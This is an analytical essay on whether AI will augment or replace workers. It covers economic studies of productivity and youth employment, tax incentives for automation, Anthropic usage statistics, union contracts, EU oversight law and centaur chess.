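"Labour-augmenting" covers only tools that improve tasks people already do, so it is narrower than what human-centred designers mean by "augmentation". Engelbart's aim of solving problems that had seemed insoluble would partly belong in the last row.

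Acemoglu and colleagues consider technology unambiguously pro-worker only when it creates new tasks. A robot can make an electrician's knowledge of cabling obsolete, and an oxygen sensor can let technicians compete with people who trained for longer, but a new kind of network creates demand for expertise that hardly anyone has yet. By one estimate, more than six in ten US workers in 2018 had specialities that did not exist in 1940. Acemoglu and colleagues consider such new work the main reason that automation has not driven labour's share of income towards zero.

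New tasks do not unambiguously benefit workers, because people who lose old tasks may not get the new ones. After 1980, automation in the United States displaced mainly production and clerical workers, while much of the new work was professional, technical or managerial and often required more education. New work can also require little expertise. Amazon created more than 1.5 million jobs between 2000 and 2024, mostly in warehouses and delivery, and the pay was low because people could learn the work quickly. Acemoglu and colleagues acknowledge both problems and add that most real technologies combine several of the five kinds.

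### Why faster workers can lose

The "up or down" in the first two rows of the table depends largely on how much more people buy when a product gets cheaper. Economists measure this with the price elasticity of demand. If the elasticity is 0.5, a 1 per cent fall in price increases sales by about 0.5 per cent.

Suppose a new tool doubles what an electrician installs in an hour, and the price of installation halves. If *g* is the factor by which output per hour rises and *ε* is the elasticity, then:

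hours of work afterwards ÷ hours before = *g*^(*ε* − 1)

| Price elasticity | Installations sold | Hours of work |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Unchanged | Down 50% |
| 0.5 | Up 41% | Down 29% |
| 1 | Up 100% | Unchanged |
| 1.5 | Up 183% | Up 41% |

The earlier example, in which one translator's tenfold gain put nine others out of work, assumed an elasticity of zero. Demand for translation is probably more elastic than that, since a company that translates only its manuals might add its customer reviews if the price halved. By contrast, a homeowner is unlikely to have the same house rewired twice just because the price fell.

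The formula assumes that labour is the only cost, that employers pass on the whole saving to buyers, and that the elasticity is the same at every price. It also holds hourly pay, quality and the prices of other things constant. The assumption about savings is especially important, because if the employer kept half the saving, the price would fall by only a quarter, and hours of work would fall by 23 per cent even with an elasticity of 1.5.

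Pay can also fall, even as workers become more productive. If an electrician did twice as many installations an hour but the price of each fell by 60 per cent, an hour of her work would bring in 20 per cent less than before, and her employer would have less to pay her with.

### Three tools for aircraft mechanics

About 161,000 people in the United States worked as aircraft mechanics and technicians in 2024, with median pay of $79,000. They need vocational training, and they need a federal certificate to work unsupervised. Acemoglu and colleagues imagine three AI tools for this work.

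The Aviation Maintenance Automator uses cameras and sensors on a hard hat to guide an untrained person through inspections and repairs. The worker provides eyes and hands until robots can do that too. Airlines would have little reason to pay for expertise they no longer needed, so mechanics' pay would fall even if airlines hired more of them. Some workers would still benefit, because people in worse jobs could become mechanics and pilots would spend less time on the ground.

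The AMT Assistant helps trained aircraft mechanics by analysing their photographs, notes and test data, asking questions, recommending tests and repairs, and completing the paperwork. It creates new tasks for mechanics, who can tackle rare faults that used to be beyond them and practise on realistic cases, as pilots do in flight simulators. It also levels expertise by letting junior mechanics do work that airlines used to reserve for senior ones, who therefore face more competition.

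The tool AMT Liftoff teaches aircraft mechanics to maintain spacecraft and then supports them on the job. Because almost nobody does this work yet, newcomers do not compete with existing workers. Acemoglu and colleagues call the tool "unequivocally" pro-worker but concede that such cases may be rare.

The Automator probably produces the largest gain over the unaided person, because it lets someone repair a jet who could not do so at all before. But it also does the most damage to the value of mechanics' expertise. A trial that compared people with and without the tool would measure the large gain but not the economic harm.

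Liftoff trains people to work as spacecraft mechanics, but the demand for those mechanics comes from rockets, so the case for the software depends on the space industry. If the industry shrank, Liftoff would train people for jobs that did not exist.

Some real tools resemble the Assistant. Schneider Electric, an electrical equipment supplier, has one that drafts maintenance recommendations for engineers to correct. It has reportedly halved the average time they take to complete a report. Acemoglu and colleagues expect the tool to increase demand for engineers and electricians, but they have no data on wages. Without such data, the time saved could just as well mean that the company needs fewer engineers.

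### Whether scarcity is the right test

The economist Joshua Gans thinks the definition of pro-worker AI contains a paradox. Under that definition, a technology should expand what workers can do and also make their expertise more valuable. But a capability becomes less scarce as more people gain it, and scarcity is part of what makes it valuable.

Gans's main example is education. When few people could read and write, those who could did very well, and mass schooling removed their advantage. By Acemoglu and colleagues' test for expertise-levelling technology, universal education would not count as unambiguously pro-worker. Gans is sure that they do not believe this about education, and he regards levelling as one of the best things a technology can do.

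A capability can become both more common and more valuable if demand grows faster than supply. Suppose 100 people can maintain spacecraft and companies want 150. Training another 30 expands what workers can do but still leaves the expertise scarce. The paradox is not a strict contradiction, but it shows that the definition depends heavily on future demand, which nobody can reliably predict when designing a tool. Gans makes a similar complaint about an AI aid for teachers that Acemoglu and colleagues present as pro-worker. The aid might lead schools to hire more teachers, or it might allow more people to teach well and so reduce differences in expertise.

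Acemoglu and colleagues say that a technology can fail their definition and still be good for society. Given that concession, Gans's objection leaves their analysis of who gains and loses mostly intact, but it weakens the definition as a guide to what developers should build. On a Chinese delivery platform, for example, couriers have to phone customers to get into buildings, which put couriers with hearing impairments at a disadvantage. A chatbot that converts between speech and text closed the gap in customer reviews, and couriers with hearing impairments then did better than the others. Acemoglu and colleagues count the chatbot as pro-worker, although hearing couriers lost an advantage that few people would want them to have kept.

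Ajay Agrawal, Joshua Gans and Avi Goldfarb argue in *The Turing Transformation* (2023) that automating one person's task can augment another person. If a machine takes over the part of a job that requires rare expertise, people who are good at the other parts can do the whole job. Researchers who set out to automate a task may therefore help more workers than they harm, depending on whose task they automate.

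In ride-hailing, navigation software automated the knowledge of streets that taxi drivers had spent years acquiring, and apps removed the need for an expensive licence. Acemoglu and colleagues count about 289,000 taxi drivers and chauffeurs in the United States in 2000 and 780,000 in 2018, a rise of 170 per cent (their main text gives around 60 per cent, which does not fit these counts). Average earnings in the occupation fell from 67 to 55 per cent of the average for the whole economy. Relative to that economy-wide average, drivers' combined earnings therefore rose to about 2.2 times their earlier level. Some of the fall per driver may reflect shorter hours, and newcomers gained only the difference between this job and their next best option. Still, many more people got work they evidently preferred to the alternatives, while established drivers lost much of the value of their knowledge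 of the streets.

The strongest reply is that newcomers gain only while their part of the job is hard to automate. In the Industrial Revolution, cotton-spinning machines made yarn cheap and increased the demand for weavers, so automating spinning augmented the work of weavers. Then factories mechanised weaving, and weavers' earnings fell by two-thirds in the early decades of the nineteenth century. Driverless taxis could cut ride-hailing drivers' earnings in the same way. Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb are right that automation often creates winners among workers, but a driver who borrows to buy a car needs the benefit to last at least until she has repaid the loan.

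### Customer support and beginners

Evidence from a customer-support company shows what expertise-levelling can look like in practice. In *Generative AI at Work* (2025), Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond studied 5,172 agents who answered customers' questions by text. An AI assistant suggested replies, which the agents could use, edit or ignore. The company introduced the assistant gradually, so the researchers could compare agents who had it with those who did not have it yet.

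The assistant increased the number of problems solved per hour by 15 per cent on average, and by about 30 per cent among less experienced and less skilled agents. The most experienced and skilled agents became slightly faster, but the quality of their work declined a little. Agents with two months' experience who used the assistant did as well as those with more than six months' experience who worked without it. The software was trained on past conversations, and it appears to have spread the best agents' habits to everyone else.

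The tool clearly augments beginners. It is less attractive for the best agents, because their conversations helped to train a tool that reduced their lead over other agents. The study measured productivity inside one company, so it cannot show what eventually happens to jobs. But if customers ask the same number of questions, a 15 per cent rise in productivity means the company needs 13 per cent fewer hours of work.

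Experienced workers sometimes gain more from AI than beginners do. Utrecht University's *Productivity of AI use in software coding not equal among users* describes an analysis of more than 30 million contributions by about 160,000 programmers. The least experienced programmers used AI most, but the productivity gains went to the experienced ones. One possible reason is that a support agent can often send a suggested reply unchanged, whereas a programmer has to judge whether a suggestion fits the rest of the software. If so, that judgement is the scarce expertise, and AI makes it more valuable. The programmers chose whether to use AI, so this comparison is less reliable than the one in the support company.

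### Code written and software released

If judgement is scarce, producing more code will not lead to an equal increase in finished software. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) tested this in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, using data on more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a platform for storing and sharing code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with one who had been similarly active exactly a year earlier, because apparent non-users today might be using AI without leaving a trace.

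The researchers compared three generations of tools. Autocomplete, which suggests code as the developer types, increased commits (saved sets of related changes) by about 40 per cent. Adding agents that work alongside the developer raised the total effect to about 140 per cent, and adding agents that work by themselves raised it to 180 per cent. The effect with all three was much smaller at later stages of production:

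| Stage | Output with AI, compared with output without it |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Commits | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests (proposals to add changes to a project) | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

Demirer and colleagues attribute the decline to bottlenecks. At each stage, people have to review, combine or approve the output of the previous stage, and they have not sped up as much. The estimated elasticity of substitution between earlier output and human effort is 0.25. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra code is useless without a proportional increase in human effort, while a high value would mean that code could largely replace that effort.

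Suppose that a 1 per cent increase in code initially raises the next stage's output by 0.5 per cent. With this elasticity and fixed human effort, doubling the code would raise that output by 21 per cent, and an unlimited amount of code would raise it by only 26 per cent. Once the code had doubled, an extra hour of human effort would add about twice as much output as before. Automating one stage can therefore make human work at the next stage more valuable. For a developer who reviews code well, this is the best economic argument for augmentation, but it holds only while code review still needs a person.

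The number of new apps rose in most of the four marketplaces the researchers examined, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise in any of them. A growing share of new apps failed to reach even a modest audience. The extra apps may be poor, or people may need more time to discover them, and the data do not show which explanation is right.

The study covers only public projects, which leaves out most software that companies write for their own use. The release figures also come only from developers who had released something shortly before adopting AI, and these figures could be too low for companies that have reorganised their work around agents. But the difference between 17.3 and 1.3 is large enough that an employer who measures AI's value in lines of code will greatly overestimate it.

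### Employment of young workers

Beginners at the support company gained the most from AI, but employers have been hiring fewer beginners in the occupations most exposed to it. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) examine records from ADP, which runs payrolls for other firms. The main data cover 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees a month from January 2021 to June 2026, all at the same set of firms. The researchers ranked occupations by how many of their tasks a language model could do or help with, then divided the ranking into five groups.

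The researchers found no sign of widespread job losses at the firms they studied. Total employment at these firms grew by about 6 per cent between November 2022, when ChatGPT appeared, and June 2026, and employment in the group of occupations most exposed to AI grew by about 4 per cent.

Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11 per cent in the two groups of occupations most exposed to AI and rose by about 10 per cent in the other three. Their employment in the exposed occupations was 19 per cent lower than if it had kept pace with the others (0.89 ÷ 1.10 = 0.81). The same calculation for July 2025 gave 15 per cent, so the gap has widened. The widely quoted figure of 13 per cent from the original 2025 version of the paper came from a different method, which adjusted for changes at each firm. Experienced workers show no comparable gap.

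The gap opened because firms hired fewer young people, not because they dismissed more. Base pay hardly changed, although the data leave out bonuses and shares.

The most relevant evidence for human-centred AI comes from comparing how people use the technology. Anthropic classifies conversations with Claude by whether the user hands over a task (automating use) or works on it with the model (complementary use). Brynjolfsson and colleagues used these classifications to score each occupation on both kinds of use. Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment growth was about 10 percentage points lower in occupations that scored one standard deviation higher on automating use. The difference was about 4 points at ages 26 to 30 and smaller still for older workers.

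Complementary use of AI had no clear association with young people's employment. Among workers in their forties, each additional standard deviation of complementary use was associated with employment growth about 2 points higher. These results fit the idea that augmentation protects jobs better than automation does, but the benefit appears among experienced workers. Claude's users may also differ from other workers in the same occupations, and employers may automate most where they already planned to hire less.

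Other events could explain part of the gap. US interest rates began to rise in March 2022, remote work may have made firms less willing to train beginners, and the pandemic disrupted education. The table compares employment growth among 22- to 25-year-olds in the most and least exposed groups after adjusting for each of these. The figures differ from the 19 per cent above because the table covers only these two groups and only firms with data since 2018.

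| Adjustment | Difference in employment growth |
|---|---|
| None | −18 points |
| Exposure to interest rates | −18 points |
| Remote work | −15 points |
| Share of workers with a degree | −9 points |
| All three | −8 points |

Interest rates and remote work explain little of the difference here, though another research team, using online profiles and job advertisements, found that remote work explains much more. The adjustment for education is harder to interpret. Graduates may have had separate problems since the pandemic, in which case the smaller figures are closer to AI's effect. But AI may harm workers by reproducing what they learned in formal education, and adjusting for education would then hide part of its effect. With all three adjustments, the remaining 8-point difference could be due to chance.

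Exposed occupations also boomed during the pandemic, so some of the later decline was a return to normal. But by November 2022 their relative level was back to about where it had been in 2018 and 2019, and it kept falling for more than three years.

A larger concern is that these firms may not represent the country. Between 2022 and 2024 the gap between the most and least exposed groups was 13 points in the payroll data, but only 2 points in a large government survey, where it could be due to chance. The two sources agree closely for professional, information and financial services, and differ mainly for education, health and public administration. Young people may also have found work at small new firms that the payroll data miss. *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), by the same three economists, adds that the estimates that adjust for each firm's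 overall hiring have become more sensitive to the choice of method.

The Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research reports that other researchers have found similar effects on the hiring of young workers in the United States and Britain. AI plausibly explains part of the gap, because the decline is greatest where people use AI to automate tasks, a pattern the rival explanations do not predict. But Brynjolfsson and colleagues describe their findings as early indicators, and the size of AI's effect remains unknown.

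They suggest that AI is better at reproducing knowledge from textbooks and written procedures than the knowledge people acquire through practice. This would help explain why experienced workers have kept their jobs. But if firms keep cutting junior positions, Bainbridge's worry about the successors of experienced plant operators will apply to these occupations too.

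## Why developers and employers favour replacement, and proposals to change that

A company that stops hiring beginners saves their wages immediately. The resulting shortage of experienced staff may take ten years to appear, and it will affect the company's competitors too. Some economists think the people who develop, buy and tax AI all face lopsided incentives like this, so society gets more replacement and less augmentation than it would choose.

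### The Turing Trap

Erik Brynjolfsson argues in his essay "The Turing Trap" (2022) that the goal of imitating people has had too much influence on AI research, with bad economic consequences. The title refers to the mathematician Alan Turing, who proposed in 1950 to test a machine by whether people could tell its written conversation from a person's.

He reasons that when a machine can do a worker's job, her employer has less need to pay her well. Suppose a translator's work is worth $50 an hour to an agency. If the agency cannot do without her, she can bargain for up to $50. Once a program does equally good work for $5, the agency has no reason to pay her more than $5. If she instead worked with a tool that only a translator could operate, and it made her work worth $80 an hour, she could bargain for up to $80. How much she received would depend on how many other translators could use the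 tool equally well.

Brynjolfsson argues that workers who lose economic power also lose political power. Wealth and influence pass to the people who own the machines, leaving everyone else with little leverage to bargain for a share. This is a trap because the people who would most want to change the situation no longer have the power to do so.

Brynjolfsson also argues that imitation creates less wealth than augmentation. If an inventor in ancient Greece had automated all the work of the time, people would have had plenty of pottery, clothing and leisure, but no vaccines or aeroplanes. Most of the rise in living standards since then has come from things nobody in ancient Greece could have made. He accepts that automation brings large benefits, and objects only to too much of it.

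Erik Brynjolfsson thinks technologists, business executives and governments all favour automation too heavily over augmentation. Technologists see matching a human as a famous goal, and it is easy to measure, which is one reason he later proposed centaur evaluations, which test people and AI working together. Executives can often replace one worker with a machine and leave the rest of the process alone, whereas augmentation may require new roles, training and products. Governments tax labour more heavily than capital, which encourages employers to automate.

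The weakest part of the argument is its emphasis on imitation. Cotton-spinning machines replaced spinners without resembling them, and a language model trained on human writing can give a writer useful feedback. A worker's bargaining power depends on whether her employer still needs her, however humanlike the machine is. The argument's political step also depends on institutions. Widespread replacement might not lead to the trap in a country where most people owned shares in AI companies, or where voters could still tax those companies effectively.

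### Why firms might choose the wrong technology

If a tool makes workers more productive, employers should want to buy it without any encouragement. Even without a market failure, though, they might not buy it if the tool doesn't work well enough yet or if automation is more profitable. Acemoglu and colleagues consider both reasons but doubt that they are the whole explanation.

Another of their explanations concerns what economists call rents, meaning pay above what workers could earn elsewhere. Suppose a factory produces $10 million of value a year and pays its workers $6 million, of which $2 million is rent that they can demand because only they know how to make the product. The owners keep $4 million. A new system then lets the factory use easily replaceable staff for $4 million, but it works less well, and after paying for it the factory produces only $9 million of value. The owners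 now keep $5 million, which is $1 million more than before, even though the change made the economy $1 million poorer.

Acemoglu and colleagues cite evidence that firms aim automation at tasks where workers earn high rents, meaning pay above what they could get elsewhere, and that this reduces workers' earnings. They expect managers in conflict with a union to have a similar motive, because a tool that makes workers more essential would strengthen the union. Surveillance can also reduce the need to share profits with workers, since managers who can enforce effort have less reason to reward it. For example, the call-centre company Teleperformance has used AI in Colombia to analyse video from employees' homes and send managers screenshots when someone eats at their desk or looks at their phone.

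Developers respond to what employers want to buy, but their past choices also affect what they build, which economists call path dependence. A company that has spent years learning to make and sell automation software will find it easiest to offer more of the same. Start-ups often build on large companies' platforms or hope to be bought by one of those companies, so they have reason to make compatible products. Tools for experts may also take years to develop, and some workers resist them because they would have to learn new methods.

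The last explanation is the pursuit of artificial general intelligence (AGI), which OpenAI defines as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Acemoglu and colleagues describe this goal as an ideology that influences what researchers work on and what funders pay for. The prospect of AGI also affects investment, because a company that expects it within three years has little reason to spend five years developing a tool for aircraft mechanics, even if that expectation turns out to be wrong.

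These mechanisms are plausible, but nobody knows how much difference they make. Acemoglu and colleagues acknowledge that there is no authoritative estimate of how much AI investment goes into automation, and they rely on anecdotes and their own informal assessment. Some of the failures should also partly correct themselves. If employers would pay well for tools that developers neglect, a new company could make money by selling them. So path dependence explains a delay in the arrival of such tools better than their permanent absence. The problem of rents would not correct itself this way, because the owners in the factory example profit from the worse technology and have no reason to switch back.

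### A worked tax example

Taxes, like rents, can make a less productive machine the cheaper choice. Suppose a profitable US company can employ someone for $60,000 or spend $60,000 on equipment that would do the same work for a year. The table uses federal rates for 2026 and leaves out state taxes, benefits and the small federal unemployment tax.

| | Employee | Equipment |
|---|---|---|
| Wage or price | $60,000 | $60,000 |
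| Employer's payroll tax (7.65%) | $4,590 | $0 |
| Cost before corporate tax | $64,590 | $60,000 |
| Reduction in corporate tax (21% of cost) | $13,564 | $12,600 |
| Final cost | $51,026 | $47,400 |

The company would choose the equipment at any price up to $64,590, even though the employee's wage is $60,000. The employee also pays 7.65 per cent in payroll tax and, if she is single and takes the standard deduction, about $5,020 in federal income tax. She takes home $50,390. Taxes on her work come to $14,200, or 22 per cent of what she costs the company before corporate tax.

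Equipment gets favourable tax treatment mainly because of when companies can deduct its cost. Since 2025, US law has permanently allowed them to deduct the full price of most equipment in the first year. Suppose a company buys a machine for $100 that brings in $110 a year later and is then worthless. At a tax rate of 21 per cent, the immediate deduction saves the company $21, so it has invested $79. It later pays tax on the $110 and keeps $86.90, a return of 10 per cent, the same as it would have earned with no corporate tax. If it had to wait a year for the deduction, its return would be 7.9 per cent.

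The comparison somewhat overstates the difference. Payroll taxes help the employee earn a pension, so part of what she and her employer pay is closer to saving than to tax. The equipment maker also pays taxes on its staff and profits, and passes some of that tax on in its price.

Acemoglu and colleagues want the government to tax hiring and training at the same marginal rate as investment in equipment and software. This would change decisions where the costs are close, like the one in the table. But if an AI system did the same work for $5,000, the company would still choose it under any likely tax reform.

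Equalising taxes by slowing deductions would raise the cost of all equipment, including tools that help mechanics do better work. Lowering the payroll tax would make it cheaper to employ people with or without such tools, so it is better suited to encouraging augmentation. But payroll taxes fund Social Security and Medicare, so the government would have to replace the lost revenue.

### How people use AI now

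Incentives that favour replacement might lead most people to use AI to automate tasks. Anthropic's Economic Index tracks how people use Claude, with an automatic classifier that sorts each conversation into one of five types. Anthropic counts two of these as automation. In a directive conversation, the user hands over a whole task, such as translating a document. In a feedback loop, the user asks for something, such as an edited email, and then has Claude adjust the result. Anthropic counts the other three as augmentation. They are working on a task with Claude over several rounds, asking Claude to check work, and learning.

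Anthropic (2026) gives these shares for its chat service, Claude.ai, in the January edition of the index. The August figures follow from the changes it reports. A few conversations fall into neither group.

| Conversations from | Augmenting | Automating |
|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | 56% | 41% |
| August 2025 | 47% | 49% |
| November 2025 | 52% | 45% |

In February 2026 the augmenting share was 53 per cent, according to PPC Land, a trade publication. The June edition mainly covers other measures. The 52 per cent that Kulveit and colleagues cited as a sign of growing augmentation therefore applies only to chat and is still below the January 2025 share.

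Companies can also connect their own software to Claude through an application programming interface (API), often with nobody reading each reply. Anthropic (2025) classified 77 per cent of this use as automation in August 2025. In the March edition, Anthropic (2026) reports that the share had fallen sharply by February 2026, although API use was still far more likely than chat to be directive. PPC Land attributes the fall to a change in how workflows are classified. This is plausible because Anthropic's coding agent splits its work into many small requests, which the index labels as separate tasks. As coding moves from chat to agents, the figures for both chat and API use can change even if people do each task the same way as before.

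The product seems to influence how much people delegate. In the June edition, Anthropic (2026) rates how much Claude decides for itself on a scale from 1 to 5, and the average is 0.37 points higher in Claude Code than in its chat and office products. About two-thirds of the difference comes from people delegating more when doing the same kind of task. When people write a blog post or article, the median chat conversation has 13 rounds of back-and-forth, while the median Claude Code session has a single human instruction. The difference remains when both products run on the same model. This pattern fits the claim that developers' product decisions affect how much of the work people keep, though people who want to delegate may also be more likely to choose Claude Code.

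These shares do not measure job losses, because the classifier describes conversations, not their effects on employment. If a translator asks for a list of approved terms and uses it in her own translation, the conversation is directive and counts as automation, although the tool has augmented her work. If an insurance manager works with Claude on a plan to dismiss forty claims handlers, the conversation counts as augmentation. The shares also include personal conversations, which made up 42 per cent of chat conversations in February, and each conversation counts equally, whether it is a request for a recipe or a week's work on a contract.

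Usage records also omit people whom companies never hired, such as young programmers who would otherwise have got junior jobs. *Working with AI* (2026), Anthropic's report on interviews at 58 companies that use Claude, describes few layoffs but less hiring. Anthropic's own staffing follows a similar pattern. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) report in *How employment is changing at Anthropic* that by August 2026, the company's interactive agents were working six hours for every hour its employees worked. Junior positions had become a smaller share of its technical hiring, and managers put more weight on judgement and autonomy relative to technical knowledge. The number of junior hires may not have fallen, though, and few companies resemble Anthropic.

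Surveys of users have the same limitation. In Anthropic's survey of about 9,700 people, those who used Claude in the most automated way were the most optimistic about their pay and job security. Only 10 per cent of respondents thought they were likely to lose their own job within a year, but over a third thought a junior colleague had a more than 60 per cent chance of losing theirs. The survey could reach only regular Claude users, so it provides little evidence about juniors who had already failed to find work.

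### Buying AI for hospitals and schools

Governments could change which products are worth developing by becoming more demanding customers. Acemoglu and colleagues recommend starting with health care and education, which employ many skilled people and depend heavily on public money. Government insurance programmes paid 43 per cent of the $4.9 trillion the United States spent on health care in 2023. Public money covers 92 per cent of spending on schools and 39 per cent of spending on higher education. Acemoglu and colleagues call the public the majority stakeholder in both sectors, which is true of schools but not quite of health care, at least by this measure.

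They want the government to set goals, buy tools that meet them, and adjust what its insurance programmes pay for, but not to develop the software or dictate exactly how doctors and teachers use it. The government could, for example, pay for more kinds of care from nurse practitioners who use AI. Their patients might then get treatment sooner, but doctors would face more competition. State licensing rules would also have to change, and the American Medical Association has for decades resisted giving nurse practitioners more authority.

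Public money has changed technology in hospitals before. After a 2009 law introduced payments and penalties, electronic health records spread from about 10 per cent of US hospitals to nearly all of them in less than a decade. This is good evidence that governments can get hospitals to adopt a technology, but not that the technology will help the staff. Many doctors complain about the time these records take.

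A government that wanted AI to augment workers would therefore have to pay for more specific results than the adoption of AI. For example, it could require the supplier of a nursing tool to show that nurses make fewer mistakes with it and can overrule it in the time they have during a shift. The government would need its own AI experts to judge such evidence, and Acemoglu and colleagues propose a central federal team to advise other agencies. They also suggest prize competitions in which several developers pursue the same goal. Most of the developers would fail, however, and Acemoglu and colleagues doubt that American politics would tolerate so many publicly funded failures.

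### Contracts and rights over expertise

Workers can sometimes get protection directly from employers. After their 2023 strike, Hollywood screenwriters won a contract that ran until May 2026. Under it, AI could not count as a writer, and studios could not treat its output as source material. If a studio gave a writer any material that came from AI, it had to tell the writer. Writers could use AI if the studio agreed, but the studio could not force them to.

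The rule on source material protected writers' pay. Studios generally pay less for rewriting a script than for writing an original one. Without the rule, a studio could have generated a poor first draft with AI and hired a writer at the lower rate to rewrite it. The translator in the first section faces the same problem when an agency gives her a machine's draft and pays her only to edit it. The contract prevented this for writers while still letting them use AI as a tool.

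The screenwriters' agreement did not require studios to commission as many scripts as before, so it could not prevent them from employing fewer writers. It also depended on a strong union and a five-month strike, and only about 6 per cent of private-sector workers in the United States belong to a union. Acemoglu and colleagues want workers' views to be heard through other channels too, such as civil society groups, and want health and safety rules updated to limit intrusive monitoring and insufficiently tested AI.

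The screenwriters and studios did not settle whether studios could train AI on existing scripts, and the union reserved the right to object. This is part of a larger dispute about who owns expertise. Brynjolfsson observes that knowledge held only in a worker's head gives her bargaining power, because she takes it with her when she leaves. Once software has learned it from her recorded work, her employer can use it without her. The best agents in the customer-support study were in roughly this position.

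Acemoglu and colleagues think few employees would willingly train an apprentice meant to replace them. They want the law to give people more control over how others use their skills and creative work, though they do not claim that all AI training is theft. Such legal control would mainly change who gets paid. For example, a support agent might receive a fee whenever her employer trained a model on her conversations, and could refuse if the fee was too low.

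However, an individual right might be worth very little. If a company can train on any 500 of its 5,000 agents, it can leave out those who ask for more money. Agents who negotiated together could demand much more, which is another reason to combine these rights with worker representation. The largest AI companies could also pay higher training costs more easily than start-ups could, although Acemoglu and colleagues also want more competition.

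### Laws on human oversight

Some laws protect human control directly. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act covers high-risk systems, including many that employers use to select or manage staff. Developers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, interpret its output, decide not to use the system, override or reverse its output, and stop it safely. They must also be aware of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine too much. For most systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features, two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

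These duties were due to begin in August 2026 for uses such as employment and education. An amending law in force since July 2026 has postponed them, The National Law Review reported in "EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force". They now begin on 2 December 2027 for those uses and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices.

Article 14 closely matches the question about control in the first section's test for human-centred AI. Anthropic's experiment with dangerous commands showed that formal authority is not enough, so the article's effect will depend on how regulators interpret "effectively". Article 14 also does not require that anyone do better work with the system or keep a job, so one person could oversee software that had replaced forty others.

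California's 2026 law on firing decisions made by AI alone applies the principle of human oversight to one kind of decision. A human decision-maker can notice that a warehouse worker's output fell because she was in hospital, which may be missing from the software's data. This offers little protection if a manager confirms 200 recommendations in an hour. The law also concerns how an employer chooses whom to dismiss, not whether it automates their work. The directors of an insurance company could replace all its claims handlers with software and still satisfy the principle of human oversight, because people made that decision.

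### Whether governments can choose the right technologies

The most general objection to these proposals is that nobody can predict which technologies will help workers. *The Mirage of “Pro-Worker AI” via Public Policy* (2026), published by the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank that favours free markets, makes this objection briefly. It builds on Gans's criticism of the definition of pro-worker AI and adds historical examples. Cash machines made bank branches cheaper to run, so banks opened more of them and gave tellers other work, although people had expected the machines to eliminate tellers. Spreadsheets led to new careers in financial analysis, and satellite navigation helped to create ride-hailing and delivery services.

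AEI also draws on the economist Friedrich Hayek, who argued that knowledge about an economy is scattered among millions of people and that central planners cannot collect it. An official who tried to protect the jobs of 1975 might have discouraged the spreadsheet. On this view, a government should identify a specific market failure before intervening, such as companies not paying for the damage their pollution causes. Otherwise it should help workers adapt through education, competition and a safety net, and expect higher productivity to raise wages eventually.

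Acemoglu and colleagues had answered part of this a month earlier. They name market failures, and rents are quite a specific one, because a firm can profit from a technology that makes the economy poorer. Governments also already influence the choice of technology through taxes and the hospitals and schools they pay for, so doing nothing new would not make them neutral. Equal taxes on labour and equipment, stricter competition policy and looser licensing would not require officials to choose between inventions, and AEI itself supports keeping markets competitive.

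The claim that wages will eventually follow productivity is also a prediction about technology. It may be right over a century, but weavers' earnings fell for decades after factories mechanised their work. If AEI considers the effects of AI too unpredictable to base policy on, it cannot consistently be confident that workers will benefit in the end.

The objection is much stronger against subsidies or purchases that favour a particular kind of AI. Acemoglu and colleagues themselves compare two products that illustrate the problem. A tool called Empowerment Companion guides cleaners through their tasks, answers questions and checks the finished work. Amazon's Flex app hires, monitors and dismisses delivery drivers. They guess that both use much the same technology, but consider only Empowerment Companion potentially pro-worker, because of what each employer wants from the technology. They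 admit that they cannot forecast which approach will prevail, or whether employers will eventually use Empowerment Companion the way Amazon uses Flex.

An official who approved a subsidy for Empowerment Companion could therefore end up funding surveillance. Rules about how employers use a tool require less foresight, because they can apply after people have seen its effects. A union can renegotiate a clause every few years. A school authority can buy software for one year, compare classes with and without it, and then decline to renew the contract. Such comparisons cost money and take teachers' time, but nobody has to predict which inventions will turn out like the spreadsheet.

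## Whether augmentation can last as AI becomes more capable

A trial can show whether a teacher does better work with this year's software, but not whether next year's software will still need her. Licklider himself expected symbiosis to be an interim arrangement. A common objection to human-centred AI is that the interim will soon end:

1. AI systems will become better than people at every part of a task, including noticing their own mistakes.
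2. From then on, a person who takes part adds cost, delay and errors without improving the result.
3. Companies and armies that leave people out will outperform those that keep them.
4. People will therefore lose their part in the work, whatever designers intend.

The second step has some experimental support, since people working with a stronger AI did worse on average than the AI alone. The first and third are predictions. Chess is a useful test because computers overtook the best human players almost thirty years ago.

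### Centaur chess

IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. A year later Kasparov introduced "advanced chess", in which each player consults a computer but chooses the moves. These pairs were the first centaurs. From 2005, online "freestyle" tournaments allowed any mixture of people and machines.

ChessBase's *Dark horse ZackS wins Freestyle Chess Tournament* (2005) reports that two amateurs from New Hampshire won an early freestyle chess tournament using three ordinary computers and four chess programs. In the final they beat a grandmaster who also used computers and worked with a strong colleague. Some of their opponents had ratings 1,000 points higher than theirs. Without computers, a player facing that gap could expect to score about one point in 300 games.

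Their success suggested that the scarce skill was managing the machines. According to Marginal Revolution's *“Centaur chess” is now run by computers* (2024), a centaur's main job was usually to decide which program to follow when several gave conflicting advice.

Kenneth Regan's *Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone* compares freestyle teams with computers playing by themselves between 2005 and 2008, using a later chess program as the judge. The teams made up half of the sample but produced 85 of the 100 performances that most often matched the judge's preferred moves. They did slightly worse than the computers, however, when measured by the size of their errors.

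By 2014 the centaurs' advantage was small. *The Freestyle Battle 2014* (Nickel, 2014) describes a tournament that Nickel directed. After 18 of 29 rounds, centaurs had scored 53.5 points against 42.5 for unaided programs. Of the 96 games between them, 59 were drawn, and the lead could be due to chance. Against one private program on very powerful hardware, the centaurs won four games, lost four and drew 22.

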